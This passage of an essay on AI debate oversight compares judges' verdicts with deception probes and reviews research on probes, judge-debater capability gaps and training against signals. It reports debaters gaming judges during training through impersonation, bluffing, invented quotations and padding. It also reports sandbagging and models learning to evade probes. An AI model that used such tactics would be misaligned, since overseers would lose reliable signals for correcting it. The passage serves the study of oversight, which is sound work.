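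The readers sometimes had good reason to distrust the AI. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 women, and the AI had failed to mark it correctly for 36 of them. A correct warning with a poor explanation is hard to act on, and a probe reading of 0.20 with no explanation could be even harder. These 93 cases also leave out the false alarms that the readers correctly dismissed, so they don't show that arbitration did more harm than good.

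Human auditors can also misapply the rules. In the study of overeager agents, the human reviewer and the model judges disagreed on three cases, and the researchers concluded that the reviewer had misread the rubric each time. The sample is very small, and the researchers already knew both answers when they reviewed the cases, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a person who disagrees with a model is right.

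Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgments will be among the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest comparing people's judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but accept that the results may not apply to questions whose answers nobody can verify. For those questions, overseers could only look for known biases and check that the judgments seem reasonable.

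An audit is therefore most useful when the auditor has something the judge lacked, such as the full log, more time or a way to test the claim. The pumping station's overseers could have someone take both valves apart, which would give them evidence neither debater had. If an auditor can only reread the debate, the audit is little more than another verdict, and leaving the case undecided may be better than recording either answer.

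## What decides which signal is more reliable

The pumping station's overseers can learn from past debates how often the judge and the probe were right, but those rates apply only to similar debates. The next debate may concern a new kind of failure, involve stronger debaters, or come after months of training against the same judge. Any of these changes could reverse which signal is more reliable, so overseers who set a rule in advance need to know how each signal tends to fail.

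### Probes on unfamiliar data

The best-known results for deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple material, such as statements paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They then tested them on more realistic cases, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

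That 1% comes from ordinary chat unrelated to deception. An overseer of debates needs the false-alarm rate for debaters who defend the correct answer, which could be much higher. Suppose the judge gives debater A a 0.70 probability of being correct, and the probe then flags A. If the probe flags 95% of debaters who defend a wrong answer and 1% of those who defend the correct one, A's probability falls to 0.02. If it flags 60% of those who defend the correct answer, A's probability falls only to 0.60, so the judge's verdict stands. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

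Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, found that the same recipe often failed on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The recipe presents the same factual statement as the model's response to two prompts, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to identify which prompt came before the statement. Its input leaves out the statement's last five tokens, so it has to work from text such as "The blue whale is the", which doesn't show whether the next word is "largest" or "smallest". This should make it detect an intention to deceive rather than a false sentence.

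The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, facts and token choices. The wording of the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. They then wrote prompt pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table shows the AUROC on five of these datasets.

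| Test data | General honest/deceptive pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Repeating such a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| A game in which the prompt asks for lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the general probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI's probes reversed in the same way on some new datasets. The right-hand column overstates the targeted probes' performance, because Natarajan and colleagues ran every targeted probe on each dataset and reported the best. An overseer with a new kind of debate would have to pick a pair before knowing which one works.

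When the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore differed between lies and honest replies, but the general probe had learned the wrong difference. Some of the high scores may come from quirks of each dataset, such as prompts that appear only before lies. Still, the results suggest that a few hundred labelled debates of the right kind would be more useful for training a probe than a larger set of lies from other settings.

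Neither paper tested debaters. Both debaters receive the same instruction, to argue for their assigned answer, so a probe that detects an instruction to deceive might flag both or neither. Natarajan and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play. An overseer could build a better contrast from debates with known answers, where every debater has the same instructions but only half defend a false answer.

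Another reason for caution is that a signal that takes less compute may do just as well. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with several alternatives on physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. One problem gives the area of the laboratory floor along with an object's mass (2 kg) and speed (6 m/s). Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas, but it gave that answer 2.8 times as much probability with the smallest floor as with the largest.

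The researchers wrote 155 sets of four problems and used algebra software to confirm that the detail couldn't change the answer. They called a set *sensitive* if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other. Then they tried to predict which sets were sensitive for Qwen.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations before the answer | 0.760 |
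| Classifier on the uncertainty of the next token | 0.727 |
| Comparing the outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
| Classifier on the words of the problem | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge, with no training | 0.480 |

The probe did much better than the judge and the written reasoning, which is some evidence for activations, but it had 134 labelled examples for each prediction and the judge had none. The classifier on token uncertainty had the same training as the probe, and the difference between the two could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141). That classifier needs output probabilities but not activations, so an overseer should try it before training a probe.

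It is uncertain whether the probe transfers to new problems. On 15 sets written after its training, an earlier-layer version scored 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of the overall score came from telling the types apart. When Mishra and colleagues held out a whole branch of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but probes with shuffled labels matched it often enough ($p=0.37$) that the result isn't evidence of transfer. The directions that predicted sensitivity to two types of detail were almost unrelated. The label also doesn't measure correctness, since Qwen was right about the moving object every time.

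Preference probes also usually lost their advantage on new benchmarks. All of this favours the verdict when a debate differs from those used to train the probe. In that case, the probe's reading is at most a reason to audit. The probe should take priority only after it has beaten both the verdict and a simple measure of uncertainty on labelled debates of the same kind.

### A debater's beliefs and its assigned side

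A probe on debater A might show that A's model represents the relief valve as having failed first. This would help if models argue less well for claims they represent as false, or if their activations track the truth while they argue. The evidence is mixed on both points.

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether belief affects persuasion. They measured belief by asking models repeated and paraphrased questions, without using activations. Of the 300 questions, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, and 50 asked for opinions on contested topics. The four models rarely contradicted themselves, with an average entropy over repeated answers of at most 0.021 out of a possible 1.10. The researchers still call this measure relatively weak, because a model can repeat an answer without holding anything like a belief.

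They ran the debates in two formats, with three turns of about 200 words per debater and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge:

- In *simultaneous* debates, neither debater sees the other's current speech before writing its own. Each pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders.
- In *sequential* debates, one model chooses a side, the other gets the opposite side, and the second speaker can answer the first within the same round. The judge favoured the second speaker significantly in every pairing of models except one.

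They summarised the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 400 means 91%. In simultaneous debates, OpenAI's o3 rated +111 and GPT-4o −35. The formula predicts that o3 would win 70% of their debates, and it won 69%. The researchers then rated each model twice, once for debates in which it defended its earlier answer and once for debates in which it argued against it. All four models rated higher when they defended their earlier answer. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

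Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge may have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. It picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, and the researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters also shared many beliefs. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise when a scenario set the two against each other. If the judge, Haiku, also favors the law, arguments for the law will win more often even if belief has no effect on how well a model argues. Comparing only the questions on which two debaters hold opposite beliefs would remove much of this problem.

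However, when GPT-5 rated argument quality without knowing what the models believed, it preferred their arguments *against* their own beliefs for use of evidence, clarity and relevance. Those arguments also attacked the opponent slightly more often. The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, but doubt that this explanation applies to AI. Models may also give more reasons when they defend an unpopular position.

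Activations don't settle the matter, because they can change during the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions with known answers and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". To measure how well the probe separated true answers from false ones, they calculated

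$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's log-odds that an answer is factual, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples turned the margin negative. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, so that the probe had to separate truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model gradually claimed spiritual powers and called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. This happened even when Gemma had not written the conversation and the researchers only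 replayed it as its own.

Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, and after a few turns the factuality readings swung back and forth. Debate overseers should take this result seriously, although consciousness is a poor test of truth because nobody knows the right answer. The effect was much weaker when the model read a clearly labelled science-fiction story. A judge reading a transcript may be more like a model reading that story than a debater that has spent several turns defending a side.

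Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes when they trained a model to speak as historical figures. The studies used different models and kinds of role-play, so debaters could show either result. Until someone tests debaters, running the probe on both answers before assigning sides is safer than running it mid-debate.

Even a perfect reading of a debater's belief is only as good as the belief. Let $q$ be how often the debater's model is right about questions of this kind and $r$ how often the probe identifies its belief correctly. If these errors are independent, the probe points to the correct answer with probability

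$$p=qr+(1-q)(1-r)$$

With $q=0.9$ and $r=0.95$, $p$ is 0.86, which beats a verdict that is right 80% of the time. With $q=0.7$, $p$ falls to 0.68, and even a flawless probe would raise it only to 0.70. In that case the overseers should follow the verdict, however good the probe is at detecting lies.

When both debaters are copies of one model, they probably share any false belief it holds. Probes on the two debaters would then produce the same wrong reading, so the second probe would add almost nothing to the first. The verdict may also be less reliable. As Carro and colleagues point out, a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one, which undermines the premise of debate. An overseer who suspects that the debaters' model has misunderstood the evidence therefore has little reason to prefer either signal and should have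 someone check the evidence itself.

### Debaters that outgrow the judge

If the debaters become more capable and the judge doesn't, the verdict might become less reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this by having models of different abilities compete in four games, including debate. Each game has a *Guard* that tries to oversee and a *Houdini* that tries to defeat the oversight. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

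The researchers gave every model an Elo rating in each role and compared it with the model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. They expected skill in a role to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again when further ability stops helping. For oversight, it matters which role's skill rises faster. In a game where models insert hidden flaws in code and try to detect them, the attackers' skill rose faster with general Elo.

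On three of the four sets of questions the researchers used, judges' skill in debate rose with general ability, while debaters' skill stayed flat. On the fourth set, neither rose much. The researchers say debaters' skill should be expected to stay flat, since each debater faces an opponent. More persuasive debaters therefore didn't do much harm in these games, and the accuracy of the verdict depended mainly on the judge.

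The paper's estimates for a gap of 400 general Elo points look much worse. The success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape. A judge that picks at random is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is close to useless, and debate's lead over the other games comes mostly from this 50% baseline.

These numbers come from fitted lines, and the estimate for a 400-point gap goes beyond the data, because the models tested ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a span of only 274 points. The numbers describe *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps at 90% each would succeed 73% of the time. The study used only 20 questions from each dataset. Its models date from early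 2025 or before, and none had been trained to debate. The results support improving the judge, but they don't establish the gap at which its verdict stops being useful.

Debate also helps more when the gap between the debaters and the judge is larger. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B judge coding debates by Qwen3.5-122B, then gave the same transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, mostly because the stronger judge did better in consultancy, where there is no critic. Even with debate, a weak judge's verdicts may still be less accurate than a strong judge's.

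Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the stronger ones. The paper suggests that a weak judge can check an agreement more easily than choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, they may agree on it and leave the judge with no objection to consider.

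Overseers can measure the gap between judge and debater by comparing the judge's accuracy before the debate with the debater's, instead of relying on general rankings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports only the judge's accuracy, partly because defending a false statement takes more than knowing the answer. An overseer choosing between the judge's verdict and a probe on the debater would need both figures.

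Probes need labeled training examples, and people and weaker models can't reliably label answers they can't judge. This limits how much probes can help when the debater is stronger than the judge, even though the debater's activations may contain answers that the judge can't work out. A probe can average over random labeling mistakes, and Engels and colleagues mention earlier studies in which strong models did better than the weak labels they learned from. Systematic mistakes are worse because a probe can learn them as if they were the truth.

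Bad labels also make it hard to recognise a good probe. Suppose the judge's verdicts are the only labels available and 80% of them are right. A probe that is always correct would agree with 80% of the labels, while one that copies the judge's verdicts, mistakes included, would agree with 100%. Overseers who chose the probe with the higher score would pick the copy, and its agreement with a verdict would not be evidence that the verdict was right.

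The deception probes described above avoid part of this problem because the overseer labels each example by the instruction it gave the model, so nobody has to know the correct answer. But these labels record an intention to deceive, and a debater can be honest and still wrong. Overseers can also train on easier questions that people can answer, as Maiya and colleagues did with some success, although each step to harder questions changes the data again.

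A capability gap alone therefore doesn't justify trusting the probe over the verdict. It does when the probe's labels come from something other than the weak judge, such as an engineer's inspection, and the probe stays accurate as the questions become harder. If accuracy can only be checked on easy questions, the overseer doesn't know how reliable either signal is on the hard ones, and improving the judge or running more audits would be a better use of effort than overriding the verdict.

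### Signals that become rewards

Using a signal to train the debaters changes what the signal means. Kenton and colleagues observed this with a judge's verdict. Their solver was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. They compared training the solver with a critic to training it alone, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

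With no critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, and the judge's decisions became less correlated with the truth. The solver had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, to sound authoritative, and to declare problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions included impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

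Debate slowed the decline. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Maintaining that accuracy matters more than the two-point gain over having no critic, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. With no limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing more and more. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

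When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words, the verdict became less reliable faster. The critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and often fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals had made little difference to verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where the debaters were untrained, so they may matter mainly when the debaters are learning to win and the judge is weak.

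Rewards shaped the debaters' behavior much more than instructions did. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both learned to attack and nitpick, because they got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. An overseer therefore can't keep a signal reliable by telling the debaters not to undermine it.

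A reward signal loses value as evidence because training favours whatever it accepts, including wrong arguments that happen to pass as well as correct ones. If it is easier for a model to make wrong arguments pass than to find correct ones, the signal's mistakes become more common. The figures below are invented and assume equal numbers of correct and wrong arguments.

| Stage | Correct arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | Correct share of accepted arguments | Weight of an acceptance (log-odds) |
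|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 82% | 1.50 |
| Partway through | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Late in training | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |

By the last row, the judge accepts as many correct arguments as ever, but its acceptance tells the overseer nothing.

Suppose the overseers also have a probe that accepts 80% of correct arguments and 30% of wrong ones. They never use it in training, and its errors are independent of the judge's. If the judge accepts an argument and the probe rejects it before training, the argument has a 56% chance of being correct, so the overseers should trust the judge. If the same conflict occurs partway through training, the chance is only 30%, so they should trust the probe, even though it is no more accurate than before.

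Training doesn't always ruin a signal. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose at first with and without a critic, because solving more problems correctly also earned approval. Debate helps if it keeps solving problems correctly easier than deceiving the judge. But to tell which the model is doing, an overseer needs a check that the model isn't learning to satisfy. The researchers had the correct answers. An overseer without them could combine a probe with random audits.

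The experiments tested verdicts rather than probes as rewards, but the argument applies to any signal. Models can learn to evade a probe they are trained against. If developers reward both the verdict and the probe, the two may come to agree on wrong arguments, and auditing only disagreements would miss those errors.

Keeping a probe out of training means giving up a useful training signal. Mukherjee and Sitaram's smallest model learned far more from probe labels than from verdict labels on comparisons where judges preferred the polished answer. Instead of using the probe as the reward, an overseer with enough labels could train a better judge on some of them, reward the debaters with that judge's verdicts, and reserve the probe for checking. If only the probe is accurate enough to train on, the overseer should keep another check out of training, such as a second probe built from different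 data or a fixed number of audits in every batch.

An overseer can easily let a reserved signal back into training by accident. For example, an overseer might clean up the training labels by dropping every debate in which the probe and the verdict disagree, but training then rewards only arguments that satisfy both. Choosing the training run with the fewest disagreements has a similar effect, although picking the best of 16 runs applies much less pressure than thousands of updates. An overseer who wants independent evidence later should drop debates based on what an audit found, and keep at least one set of audits that never influences training.

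A reserved probe can also become less accurate even if nobody trains against it. The phrases that mislead the judge may mislead it too, and the debaters' style may drift away from its training examples. If disagreements rise from 15% of debates to 30% during training, the judge may have become easier to fool or the probe may have stopped working. Developers can find out which by auditing the disagreements and a random sample of agreements. If the audits show that the probe has stayed accurate while the judge has become less accurate, developers should give the probe more weight in later conflicts and stop using that judge's verdicts as a reward until they have repaired it.
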